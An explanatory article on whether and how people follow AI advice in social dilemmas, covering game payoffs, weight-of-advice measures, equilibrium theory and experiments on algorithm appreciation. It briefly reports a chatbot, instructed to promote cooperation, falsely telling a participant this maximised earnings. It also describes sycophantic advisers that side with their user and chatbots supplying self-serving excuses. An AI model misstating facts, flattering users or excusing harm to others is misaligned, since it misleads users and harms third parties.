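# When people follow AI advice in social dilemmas

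## What it means to follow advice in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if everyone does so. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives the example of room-mates who share a kitchen. When one of them cleans it, all of them enjoy the result, but only the cleaner does the work. The others are free-riders, people who benefit from a joint effort without contributing to it.

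Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to clean their shared bathroom this week. If the chatbot replies that the other flatmates have been slack and an evening off is only fair, the advice is self-serving, meaning that it recommends the action with the higher payoff for the advised person, given what the others do. If the chatbot replies that the flat stays livable only if each person does a share, the advice is group-serving, meaning that it recommends an action that lowers the advised person's own payoff but raises the group's total. The questions are how much either reply changes what the person does, and whether the person follows self-serving or group-serving advice more readily.

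Researchers cannot observe the same real-life situation both with and without a chatbot's advice, so much of the evidence comes from games played for small sums of money. Because researchers set the payoffs in these games, they know who benefits from each action.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and neither sees the other's choice. Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, used these points to study chatbot advice (the row player's points come first):

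| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns a player 7 points instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more either way, game theorists call it a dominant strategy. But two defectors earn a total of 4 points, while two cooperators earn 10. Any game whose payoffs have the same ranking is a prisoner's dilemma: defecting alone earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

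On average, about half of real players cooperate. *Economic Games*, a methods guide by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), cites a meta-analysis in which 47% of players cooperated, with rates in single studies ranging from 5% to 97%. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini had earlier found a rate of 50.6% for the exact payoffs above. A baseline near one half is useful for research on advice because it leaves about as much room for advice to raise cooperation as to lower it.

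Aharon and colleagues instructed some chatbots to promote cooperation and others to promote defection, and their examples show that the reason a chatbot gives need not fit the action it recommends. A chatbot promoting cooperation told one participant that this choice would "maximize their potential earnings". This was false, because cooperating earns less whichever choice the other player makes. A chatbot promoting defection wrote that its option typically gave a good outcome "regardless of the scenario", which is a loose version of the dominance argument and more or less right. The cooperative advice used an appeal to self-interest to recommend an action that serves the group. A participant who followed it may have wanted to help the other player, or may have believed the false statement about the payoffs.

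The linear public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. In the version run by Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, four people each hold 20 tokens. A token that a player keeps is worth one coin to that player. A token that a player contributes pays 0.4 coins to every member, the contributor included. A player *i* who contributes *gᵢ* tokens earns

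*πᵢ* = 20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

Each contributed token creates 1.6 coins for the group and leaves the contributor 0.6 coins poorer. Each player earns 32 coins if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among three full contributors earns 44 coins, while the others earn 24 each. Thielmann and colleagues put the average contribution in games of this type at roughly 40% of what players hold. Since players can contribute any number of tokens from 0 to 20, researchers can also detect partial shifts in cooperation, which they couldn't do with a choice between two options.

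Atella-Suri and Kube had the same participants play a weakest-link game, which looks similar and works quite differently. Each of four players splits 20 hours between a private project and a joint one, and the joint project pays every member 1.6 coins for each hour put in by whoever put in *least*:

*πᵢ* = 20 − *gᵢ* + 1.6 × min(*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, *g*₄).

As in the public goods game, each player earns 32 coins if everyone gives full effort and 20 if no one gives any. But here a player gains nothing by free-riding. A member who drops to 10 hours while the others stay at 20 earns 26 coins instead of 32 and leaves the others with 16 each. Players do best by matching the lowest effort they expect from the others, so every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing their effort alone. The risk is misjudging the others, since a player who puts in 20 hours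 when someone else puts in none earns nothing.

The stag hunt is the same kind of problem with only two players and two options. Babin and Chauhan (2024) told participants in *Chatbot or Humanaut* that choosing Yellow guarantees 50 tokens. If both players choose Blue, each gets 100, but a player who chooses Blue alone gets nothing. Blue pays more than Yellow on average only if the other player is more likely than not to choose Blue.

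Babin and Chauhan also used the dictator game, in which one player divides 100 tokens with a recipient. The recipient makes no choice, so the dictator doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. Dictators give away about 30% on average, according to Thielmann and colleagues, and around a third give nothing. Advice to give more is generous but not group-serving in the sense above, because giving doesn't change the two players' total of 100 tokens.

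Researchers disagree about which of these games count as social dilemmas. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, required first that each individual do better by defecting whatever the others do, and second that all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game meet both conditions. The stag hunt and the weakest-link game fail the first, which makes them coordination problems. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, relaxed the first condition, requiring only that the uncooperative choice be tempting at times. Their definition includes the "assurance dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt, because a player who cares most about beating the partner, or who expects the partner to compete, still has a reason not to cooperate. Babin and Chauhan described the stag hunt, the dictator game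 and a two-player public goods game as "classic social dilemmas" in a 2024 draft, but called them bargaining games in the abstract of the journal version, *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2026).

Dawes's strict definition is more useful for studying advice. A stag hunt player who follows advice to choose Blue, trusting the partner to do the same, gives up nothing for anyone else. The game may show whether advice can build confidence in other people, but it cannot show whether people will accept a loss because an adviser recommends it. Testing that requires a game that sets the player's payoff against the group's, such as the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

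"Self-serving" refers to the payoffs on offer, but a player may care about other things too. Dawes remarks that few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. A player who cooperates after being told that defection pays more may fully understand the game.

### First answer, advice, final answer

A standard way to measure the influence of advice is the judge–advisor experiment, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, applied it to machine advice. Their participants guessed the number of people in a photograph, saw an estimate described as coming from either an algorithm trained on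 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and guessed again. Only the label differed, so the design can detect algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm.

The usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If someone first answers 100, hears advice of 140 and settles on 112, they have moved 12 of the 40 units towards the advice, so their score is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. A score of 0 means the answer did not change, 0.5 means the person moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. When the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so Bogert and colleagues drop those cases.

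The score is negative when a person moves away from the advice. If the same person had gone down to 88, the score would be −0.3. Bogert and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which would make this score positive 0.3. But they also report excluding scores below −1, which are possible only if the sign is kept.

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range for the mean weight people give to advice. This is a sign of egocentric discounting, people's tendency to favour their own opinion over equally good advice. Individual scores typically form three clusters: people who ignore the advice, people who adopt it fully, and people who land somewhere between. For a group that depends on contributions, it matters whether a mean of 0.3 comes from everyone moving a little towards the advice or from 30% adopting it fully and 70% ignoring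 it.

Weight of advice is easy to apply to the public goods game. A player who first plans to contribute 5 tokens, hears a recommendation of 20 and contributes 8 has a weight of advice of 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. The measure works poorly in the prisoner's dilemma, where players can only cooperate or defect. Each player scores 0 or 1, and anyone who already planned to do what the adviser recommends has no score. Asking for a first choice may also change the final one, if people dislike going back on a choice they have just stated. Estimation tasks, such as judging how many people are in a photograph, also have a correct answer, whereas the choice between cooperating and defecting depends partly on what the player values. A high weight of advice in an estimation task is therefore good evidence that people trust a machine's information, but weaker evidence that they would let the machine settle a conflict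 between their own interest and someone else's.

### Match rate and advice effect

Experiments with games often skip the first answer and compare groups of people instead. These comparisons produce two different numbers that readers easily confuse.

Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose 50% of players cooperate when they get no advice, and 60% of comparable players cooperate after an AI recommends it. The match rate, the share of people whose choice agrees with the advice, is 60%. The advice effect, the difference in behaviour that the advice made, is 10 percentage points. Most of the people who "followed" the advice would have cooperated without it. Another way to put the effect is that, of every 50 players who would otherwise have defected, 10 switched, or one in five. (That is a net figure. If the recommendation also irritated 5 would-be cooperators into defecting, then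 15 must have switched the other way.)

The gap between the two numbers grows when the baseline is lopsided, and then it can produce a wrong answer to the question of which kind of advice people follow more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of players cooperate without advice, and that either recommendation wins over exactly one in five of the people who would have acted otherwise:

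| | Advice to cooperate | Advice to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without advice | 80% | 80% |
| Cooperate after advice | 84% | 64% |
| Match rate | 84% | 36% |
| Advice effect | 4 points | 16 points |

The players were, by construction, equally open to group-serving and self-serving advice. The match rate was still much higher for group-serving advice, while the advice effect was four times as large for self-serving advice. The whole difference comes from how many players would not have made the recommended choice without advice. A fair comparison therefore needs the baseline as well as the effects.

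Measuring the effect of advice also requires comparable groups. Aharon and colleagues had the necessary baseline, a group that played without any chatbot. In one part of Babin and Chauhan's experiment, however, players chose whether to read advice from a human or from a chatbot. People who chose the chatbot may have differed from the others before reading the advice, so a gap between the two groups could reflect those differences as much as the advice.

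### Adviser, partner, delegate

An AI can have several roles in a social dilemma, and results about one role do not necessarily apply to another. An AI adviser recommends an action but leaves the decision to the person. To study this role, Aharon and colleagues gave participants four minutes to chat with a version of ChatGPT before they played against another person.

An AI partner is the other player in the dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a chatbot and could exchange messages with it. Such a partner may well urge cooperation, but a sensible player will read the message as a clue to the chatbot's own next move. People may cooperate often with an AI partner because they expect it to cooperate back, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether they would take its advice on how to treat a third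 person.

A delegate makes the decision on someone's behalf. Atella-Suri and Kube mention experiments in which an AI makes one side's choice in this way. Once the flatmate has handed the cleaning rota to a program, there is no recommendation to accept or refuse, so researchers can measure only the flatmate's willingness to delegate. In practice, someone who copies every recommendation without reading it behaves much like someone who has delegated, but a person with an adviser can still refuse and remains the one who acted.

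Advisers can also favour whoever is asking. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or other people's interests warrant. The flatmate's chatbot receives only one account of whose turn it is to clean the bathroom, and the other flatmates are not there to correct it.

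## Theory: when a player has reason to follow a recommendation

Game theory has an exact test for whether a recommendation will hold. Imagine a mediator who picks an action for every player, perhaps at random, and tells each player only their own. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls the arrangement a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by doing something else while the others follow their suggestions. Players apply the test after hearing their own suggestion, because it may give away something about what the others heard. If a player hears the suggestion *x*, then for every alternative *y*

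Σ P(*s* | *x*) × *u*(*x*, *s*) ≥ Σ P(*s* | *x*) × *u*(*y*, *s*).

Here *s* ranges over the suggestions the other players may have heard, P(*s* | *x*) is the probability of *s* given *x*, and *u* is the player's payoff. Economists call this an obedience condition.

One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two players each yield or stand firm. They get 6 points each if both yield and nothing if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The mediator chooses with equal probability between "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", and tells each player only their own part. A player who hears "stand firm" knows that the other heard "yield", so obeying gets them 7 points instead of 6. For a player who hears "yield", the other is equally likely to have heard either recommendation, so yielding averages 4 points and standing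 firm 3.5. Both players obey and average 5 points, slightly more than the 4⅔ they would average in the symmetric equilibrium without a mediator. The recommendations must be private because if both players could see that the plan was "both yield", each would have reason to stand firm, expecting 7 points instead of 6.

In a prisoner's dilemma no such scheme can produce cooperation among players who care only about their own points. Take the game that Aharon and colleagues used, with payoffs of 5, 1, 7 and 2. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, defecting gains

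*p* × (7 − 5) + (1 − *p*) × (2 − 1) = 1 + *p* points.

The gain from defecting is positive for every *p*, so a player who only wants to maximise money defects even when advised to cooperate. The gain also grows with *p*, so advice that makes such a player more confident that the other will cooperate increases the gain they expect from defecting.

Advice to defect always meets the obedience condition, but players who only want to maximise their money would defect without it, so their match rate would be 100% and the advice effect zero. If either kind of advice changes behaviour in this game, some players must want something besides money or have misunderstood the payoffs.

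Players can sometimes do better by agreeing in advance to do whatever the mediator says, even if they would ignore some suggestions once they heard them. Forges and Ray (2024) give an example in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. In their game, committing beforehand earns each player 4 points on average, while a player who stays out earns at most 8/3. Such a commitment is close to handing the decision to a delegate. It doesn't secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner has committed to cooperate still earns more by staying out and defecting.

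In the weakest-link game, each player's payoff is 20 − own effort + 1.6 × the group's lowest effort. A player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so a recommendation that all four choose an effort of 20 meets the obedience condition.

The outcome where everyone gives 20 is still fragile, because one person can spoil it. Let *q* be the chance that all three others give 20, and suppose that otherwise at least one of them gives nothing. Giving *g* then pays 20 + (1.6*q* − 1) × *g* on average, so giving is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625. If the three decide independently, each must comply with a probability of about 0.855, since 0.855³ ≈ 0.625. A player who thinks each of the others is 80% likely to follow the advice would therefore earn more on average by ignoring it. A widely trusted adviser can do a lot of good here without anyone having to sacrifice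 anything.

### Beliefs about the other player

Many people do not want to exploit a partner who cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, model this by subtracting a penalty for unequal outcomes from a player's own payoff. With two players,

utility = own payoff − *a* × (points behind the other) − *b* × (points ahead of the other).

The weight *b* works like guilt. Set *a* to zero for the moment. A lone defector finishes 6 points ahead, so that outcome is worth 7 − 6*b* instead of 7, and cooperating is the better choice if

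*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (6*b* − 1).

With *b* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. At *p* = 0.4, cooperating is worth 2.6 and defecting 2.8. At *p* = 0.6, cooperating is worth 3.4 and defecting 3.2. Advice that raises the player's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes their choice from defecting to cooperating, without changing the payoffs or the player's values. This player is a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates if they expect enough others to do so. When *b* is below one third, the threshold is above 1, so no belief about the other player makes cooperating the better choice.

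Setting *a* to zero makes the example too optimistic. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and a lone cooperator finishes 6 points behind. With *a* included, the threshold is (1 + 6*a*) ÷ (6*a* + 6*b* − 1). If both weights are 0.5, the threshold is 0.8, so raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 does not change the player's choice. Under their assumptions the threshold never falls below 0.63, however strong the guilt. Yet about half of players cooperated when Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini ran this exact game. Either the cooperators expected far more cooperation than there was, or they had other reasons too.

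The model fits experienced players better than new ones. Fehr and Schmidt estimated the weights mostly from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. By their estimate, 40% of people have a *b* above 0.5. In a typical four-person public goods game that returns half of each contribution to every member, cooperation requires all four players to be above that level, which happens in 2.56% of groups. The model therefore predicts that almost everyone gives nothing. In the studies they collected, 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round. Someone who plays once, after a few minutes with a chatbot, has less experience with the game than someone in a tenth round.

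Advice is harder to make effective in larger groups. In the public goods game in which each contributed token pays 0.4 coins to all four members, anyone with *b* below 0.6 is worse off contributing, whatever the others do. One such member makes zero contributions the only equilibrium, because the others would resent earning less than that member. Advice that works through beliefs would have to convince each member that all three others will contribute.

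### A cost of going against the advice

A person may also follow advice because being wrong is worse after ignoring it than after following it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a judge who decides whether to release a defendant after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. If the judge releases someone against the recommendation and that person commits a crime, the judge suffers an extra loss. This loss may come from an audit or public blame. It may also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, if the judge treats the recommended action as the reference point.

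Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one are equally bad. Without advice, the judge releases anyone whose risk is at most one half. If a wrong release counts double when the algorithm recommended jail, the cut-off drops to one third. The judge now jails some people who seem fairly safe based on the judge's own information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this over-adherence makes decisions worse on average, and they suggest that algorithms should sometimes withhold a recommendation when their predictions are uncertain.

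A money-maximiser in the prisoner's dilemma never incurs this extra loss by defecting, because defecting is never a mistake for them. The conditional cooperator with *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0 loses 1 unit of utility by mistakenly defecting against a cooperator or cooperating with a defector. If mistakes made against advice count double, this player's threshold falls from one half to one third after advice to cooperate and rises to two thirds after advice to defect. Such a player who thinks the other is 40% likely to cooperate would then cooperate if advised to, without changing their estimate.

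A simpler assumption, which McLaughlin and Spiess do not make, is that people dislike any departure from a recommendation, whether or not it turns out badly. This dislike could lead even someone who otherwise cares only about money to follow a recommendation to cooperate, if avoiding the discomfort is worth more to them than the 1 + *p* points gained by defecting. Aharon and colleagues paid 10 pence per point in their chatbot experiment, so discomfort worth 20 pence would have been enough. Compliance at these stakes is weak evidence of whether people would follow advice that cost them a month's rent.

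### Norms and excuses

Advice can also change how people judge an action, including their own. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2018), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, model someone who can pay a personal cost to benefit others. Some people care about the benefit more than others do, and everyone wants to look like the caring kind. They may want this in their own eyes too, because people later remember what they did better than why they did it. Leaving aside problems of self-control, which are also in the model, the net gain from acting is

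*v* × *e* − *c* + *m* × (improvement in image),

where *v* is how much the person cares, *e* is the expected benefit to others on a scale from 0 to 1, *c* is the personal cost, and *m* is the weight the person gives to image. A person's image is the value of *v* that an observer would guess.

A norm can sustain itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Half the people have *v* = 10 and half have *v* = 0, with *c* = 6 and *m* = 0.4. If observers expect caring people to act, they assume that anyone who acts has *v* = 10 and anyone who doesn't has *v* = 0. Acting then improves a person's image by 10, which is worth 4, so a caring person acts whenever *e* is at least 0.2. If observers expect nobody to act, they learn nothing from inaction and guess the average, 5. Acting then improves a person's image by only 5, which is worth 2, so a caring person acts only when *e* is above 0.4. The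 indifferent half never act.

For any *e* between 0.2 and 0.4, both norms are stable, so the same flatmates, with the same opinion of dirt, could either clean or not. If everyone hears that taking turns is the proper thing to do, the advice could move the flat from not cleaning to cleaning, because it changes what the flatmates will think of whoever skips a turn.

Excuses instead change what a player believes about *e* or *c*. Bénabou and colleagues call arguments "absolving narratives" if they play down the harm, exaggerate the cost of doing the right thing, blame the victim or deny responsibility. They assume that the norm of inaction prevails wherever it is stable, since both kinds of people prefer it for themselves. This puts the cut-off in the example at 0.4. A caring flatmate who believes *e* is 0.6 cleans the bathroom. If a chatbot persuades this flatmate that the others barely notice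 the dirt, and *e* falls to 0.3, the flatmate stops cleaning. Flatmates who accept the same argument wouldn't expect even a caring person to clean, so they still guess 5 rather than 0. The excuse is valuable because it both saves effort and protects the person's image. "Responsibilizing narratives", such as asking what would happen if everyone did the same, raise *e*.

The assumption that image matters has some experimental support. Bénabou and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk in which participants could earn money by giving someone else an electric shock. Participants who saw their own face in a mirror or on live video were about 25% less likely to give the shock.

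It is harder to excuse defecting in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma than in a shared flat, because the payoff table shows that cooperating gives the other player 4 extra points if that player cooperates and 5 if not. An adviser can't plausibly play down that benefit, so it has to argue that the partner will defect anyway or that nobody takes such games seriously. Outside the laboratory, people can usually dispute how much harm defecting does. Experiments with fully stated payoffs may therefore understate how much a chatbot's excuses can affect behaviour.

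### Where the predictions differ

If people follow advice because of what they learn about others, there is no general reason to expect self-serving advice to be more effective than advice to cooperate. Only people with enough guilt respond to either kind, and the effect depends on how close their estimate of *p* already is to their threshold. Reluctance to depart from a recommendation also affects the conditional cooperator in the example equally strongly, whichever action is recommended. A publicly recommended norm could also support either action.

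The wish for an excuse gives self-serving advice an advantage, at least when people can choose whether to ask for advice. Someone who is cooperating reluctantly, mainly for the sake of image, gains from hearing a good reason to stop but not from hearing a good reason to carry on, which they may prefer not to hear. Bénabou and colleagues derive this kind of avoidance, in which people stay away from a request altogether because they expect image concerns to push them into doing more than they would like. An experiment that assigns advice at random removes the choice of whether to ask, and could miss much of the advantage that self-serving advice has in everyday life.

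The effect of advice depends partly on whether other people know about it. A conditional cooperator who learns that the partner also heard "cooperate" has some reason to raise *p*, as long as the partner isn't a money-maximiser. Private advice can raise *p* only if the adviser seems to know something about the partner. A player has reason to fear blame for ignoring a recommendation only if someone else can find out about it, whereas loss aversion doesn't depend on anyone else knowing. An excuse that nobody else hears can ease a player's guilt, but it can't placate other people. If the player does tell them, they may suspect that the player went looking for an excuse, and a player who says "I asked the chatbot, and it agreed I could skip this week" has admitted to doing so. Bénabou and colleagues give the example of the acquaintance who always has a good excuse not to help.

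A careful player who knows that a chatbot would recommend cooperation in any circumstances should not treat its advice as evidence about the partner. Aharon and colleagues therefore predicted that their chatbots would not influence participants who knew about the chatbots' bias. But those participants also knew that their partner had the same chatbot and was aware of its bias. If some people comply anyway, a player who knows that both heard "cooperate" has reason to expect more cooperation, so the advice could still have an effect in theory.

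Bénabou and colleagues also distinguish narratives, which give reasons, from imperatives, which are bare commands such as "do not lie". People obey an imperative only if they think its source is competent and means well, so they should ignore one from a source they know is biased. A narrative can persuade whatever its source, provided it contains a "grain of truth". On this account, a chatbot that gives reasons should keep more of its influence once its bias is known than one that only gives instructions. Because excuses are reasons, disclosing the bias may do little to weaken them.

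Compliance alone does not show which of these mechanisms explains it. Forges and Ray report that most participants in laboratory games follow a mediator's recommendations, and that researchers have struggled to distinguish between the possible explanations.

### When everyone has a personal AI

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies a large population of players who all take instructions from AI providers. Each provider tries to maximize its clients' total earnings, and clients don't know who advises their opponent. If every provider advises only one side of the game, such as the row players, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect, just as self-interested players would without AI advice.

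The result changes if a single provider advises players on both sides, because its clients often meet each other. In one example, one provider advises 90% of the players in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. With the payoffs 5, 1, 7 and 2, the large provider does best to tell all its clients to cooperate. They average 4.6 points, compared with 2 if it told them to defect. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average 6.5 by exploiting the large provider's clients.

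That outcome depends on clients following the recommendation. A client of the large provider who secretly defected would also average 6.5, a gain of 1.9 points (1 + *p*, with *p* = 0.9). Shaki and colleagues assume that clients comply, citing studies in which people followed AI advice against their own judgement and interests. They also note that today's assistants typically aim to help the individual user. An assistant that maximised each user's own points would recommend defection to everyone, however many clients it had.

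Providers can also sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can approximately support any feasible outcome that gives each provider more than the others could hold it to. Providers see which actions players took but not whose clients took them, so it is hard to work out whom to punish. In the proof, one provider at a time makes occasional secret test moves. If the observed change is too large for that provider to have caused alone, the others clear that provider and move on to the next.

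Personal assistants also make it harder for others to give advice. In Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, an adviser wants to steer someone's estimate towards a target but doesn't know whether that person will also consult a personal AI. The person averages their own initial estimate with the recommendations they receive, giving more weight to the sources they trust more. The adviser can predict the AI's recommendation, and so exaggerates their own in the opposite direction.

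To apply the model to a contribution decision, suppose a building manager wants a tenant to pay 10 euros into a repair fund. The tenant already leans towards 10, but a personal AI would recommend 0. The tenant trusts the manager, the AI and their own first view equally, and consults the AI half the time. The manager's best request is then about 13.1 euros. The tenant pays about 11.5 without consulting the AI and 7.7 after consulting it, so the manager misses the target either way. If the tenant always consulted the AI, the manager could ask for 20 and get exactly 10. The manager's loss is the average squared difference between the payment and the 10-euro target. It is zero when the tenant never or always consults the AI and, in this example, greatest when the tenant consults it 60% of the time. More trust in the AI always increases the loss, but the manager exaggerates most when trust is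 moderate. Exaggeration has little effect when trust is very high.

Liu and Sinchaisri built the model for forecasts, where there is a fact to estimate. The tenant in the example treats every recommendation as evidence about the right amount, without asking why the manager's figure is so high. A tenant who noticed the exaggeration would discount it. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, 69 participants forecast figures for a city government, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. When participants saw recommendations from both an official AI and a personal AI, they gave their first answer about a third of the weight. A simple form of counteraction reduced but did not eliminate their average error.

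## Estimation experiments: how much weight people give to human and machine advice

In an estimation task, a participant guesses a date, a distance or the size of a crowd, and often earns more for being accurate. Nobody else loses anything if the participant takes good advice. A participant who ignores it must doubt the adviser, think too highly of their own guess, or dislike changing it. These experiments therefore measure how much people trust advice when there is no conflict of interest.

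### Discounting other people's advice

People usually move less than halfway towards advice, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) measured this tendency, called egocentric discounting, in three studies and asked in a fourth how much people would pay for advice. Participants also formed opinions of an adviser quickly and revised them unevenly, so advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

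In a later experiment, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After each answer, a computer showed them an estimate picked at random from earlier students' answers, and they could revise their own. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advice was off by about 50 years on average, so it was no less accurate than the students' own first answers, which were off by about 56.

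A weight of 0.5 is the usual benchmark because averaging two guesses cancels some of their errors. Suppose two people are equally accurate, and their errors are independent and average zero. If one of them gives the other's estimate a weight of *w*, the variance of the final error is *w*² + (1 − *w*)² times that of a single guess. This multiplier is 1 when *w* is 0, about 0.61 when *w* is 0.27, and 0.5 when *w* is 0.5. Someone who always moved 27% of the way toward the other estimate would therefore get nearly 80% of the possible reduction in variance. Yaniv's students cut their average error from 56 years to 45. By Yaniv's calculation, raising every weight by 0.17 would have reduced the remaining error by only another 3% to 6%, so discounting advice in tasks like this one is a real bias but adds fairly little error.

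Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early research in *Advice taking and decision-making* and grouped the likely influences on advice-taking into features of the people, the advice arrangement and the task. They thought pooling results statistically would have to wait for more studies. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 129 samples, covering 17,296 participants, in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found an average weight of advice of 0.39.

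This is higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that Himmelstein and Budescu give as the common range, partly because many of the pooled studies described the adviser as an expert or the advice as an average of many guesses. The average weight was 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The true overall figure may be below 0.39, since the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights were never published. Participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. When Bailey and colleagues took other features into account, only the description of the adviser predicted the overall weight, so calling an adviser an AI could plausibly matter too.

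### Why people favour their own answer

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. Someone who knows more about a subject can recall more reasons, and should therefore discount advice more. The more accurate half of the students did give advice less weight, 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the other half. Yaniv argues that a general tendency to flatter oneself would not vary with knowledge in this way. A need to look consistent also fits poorly, because the students answered privately and did not have to justify their answers. But the same pattern would appear if well-informed students simply realised that they were well informed.

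Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate, adjust it towards the advice and stop too soon. Anchoring would produce many small adjustments, but it does not easily explain why some people don't change their estimate at all while others abandon it completely.

A third explanation is overconfidence, the belief that one is a better judge than the adviser. An experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) helps to separate it from the other two, although it was run for a different purpose. The 403 participants learned that they would estimate where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, and were asked whose estimate should determine their bonus. Among those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 12% rejected the model, compared with 34% among those choosing between the model and themselves.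 Participants chose before seeing any information about the state or making an estimate, so they had no first number to anchor on and no reasons to recall. They were also more confident in their own future estimate than in another participant's. Overconfidence fits this result better than the other two explanations do, though some participants may just have wanted to earn the bonus themselves.

*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compared people who combined two other people's estimates with people who revised their own. Both groups received the same feedback about past accuracy. Participants tended to average the two estimates when both came from other people, but often ignored advice when one was their own. Neither access to the reasons behind an estimate nor an inflated view of oneself adequately explained the difference.

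### What an average weight hides

Few answers in Yaniv's first study had a weight close to the mean of 0.27. Of the 450 answers, 58% had a weight of 0.3 or less, 20% were between 0.3 and 0.7, and 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more.

This spread affects how much the advice improves accuracy. Suppose advisers and participants are equally accurate. If 27% of a group adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it, the group gains no accuracy, because each final answer is still one person's unaided guess. If everyone instead moves 27% of the way toward the advice, the group gets the 80% of the possible improvement calculated above.

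Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as two steps. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move toward the advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed widely, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

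People who move a third of the way towards advice in an estimation task would have to either follow or reject a recommendation in a prisoner's dilemma. Estimation experiments do not test which they would do, so a mean weight of 0.39 does not mean that 39% of players would change their choice.

### Advice from algorithms

The usual reference for algorithm aversion, the tendency to give advice less weight or refuse it because it comes from an algorithm, is a set of experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). As Logg and colleagues describe them, participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and a person's, either their own or someone else's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, participants chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more tolerant of human mistakes. Participants who had seen no past performance either preferred the algorithm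 or had no clear preference. The experiments show a harsh reaction to errors, though later papers often cited them as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

Logg and colleagues tested for a general dislike by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. The advice in most of their experiments was an average of earlier participants' answers, so they could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. The participants gave it these weights:

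| Task | Participants | "Human" advice | "Algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photo | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict who will find whom attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

This is algorithm appreciation, and it appeared even in the matchmaking task, where one might expect people to trust human intuition. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the matchmaking result. The researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice labeled as human, by about the same margin as participants actually favored advice labeled as coming from an algorithm.

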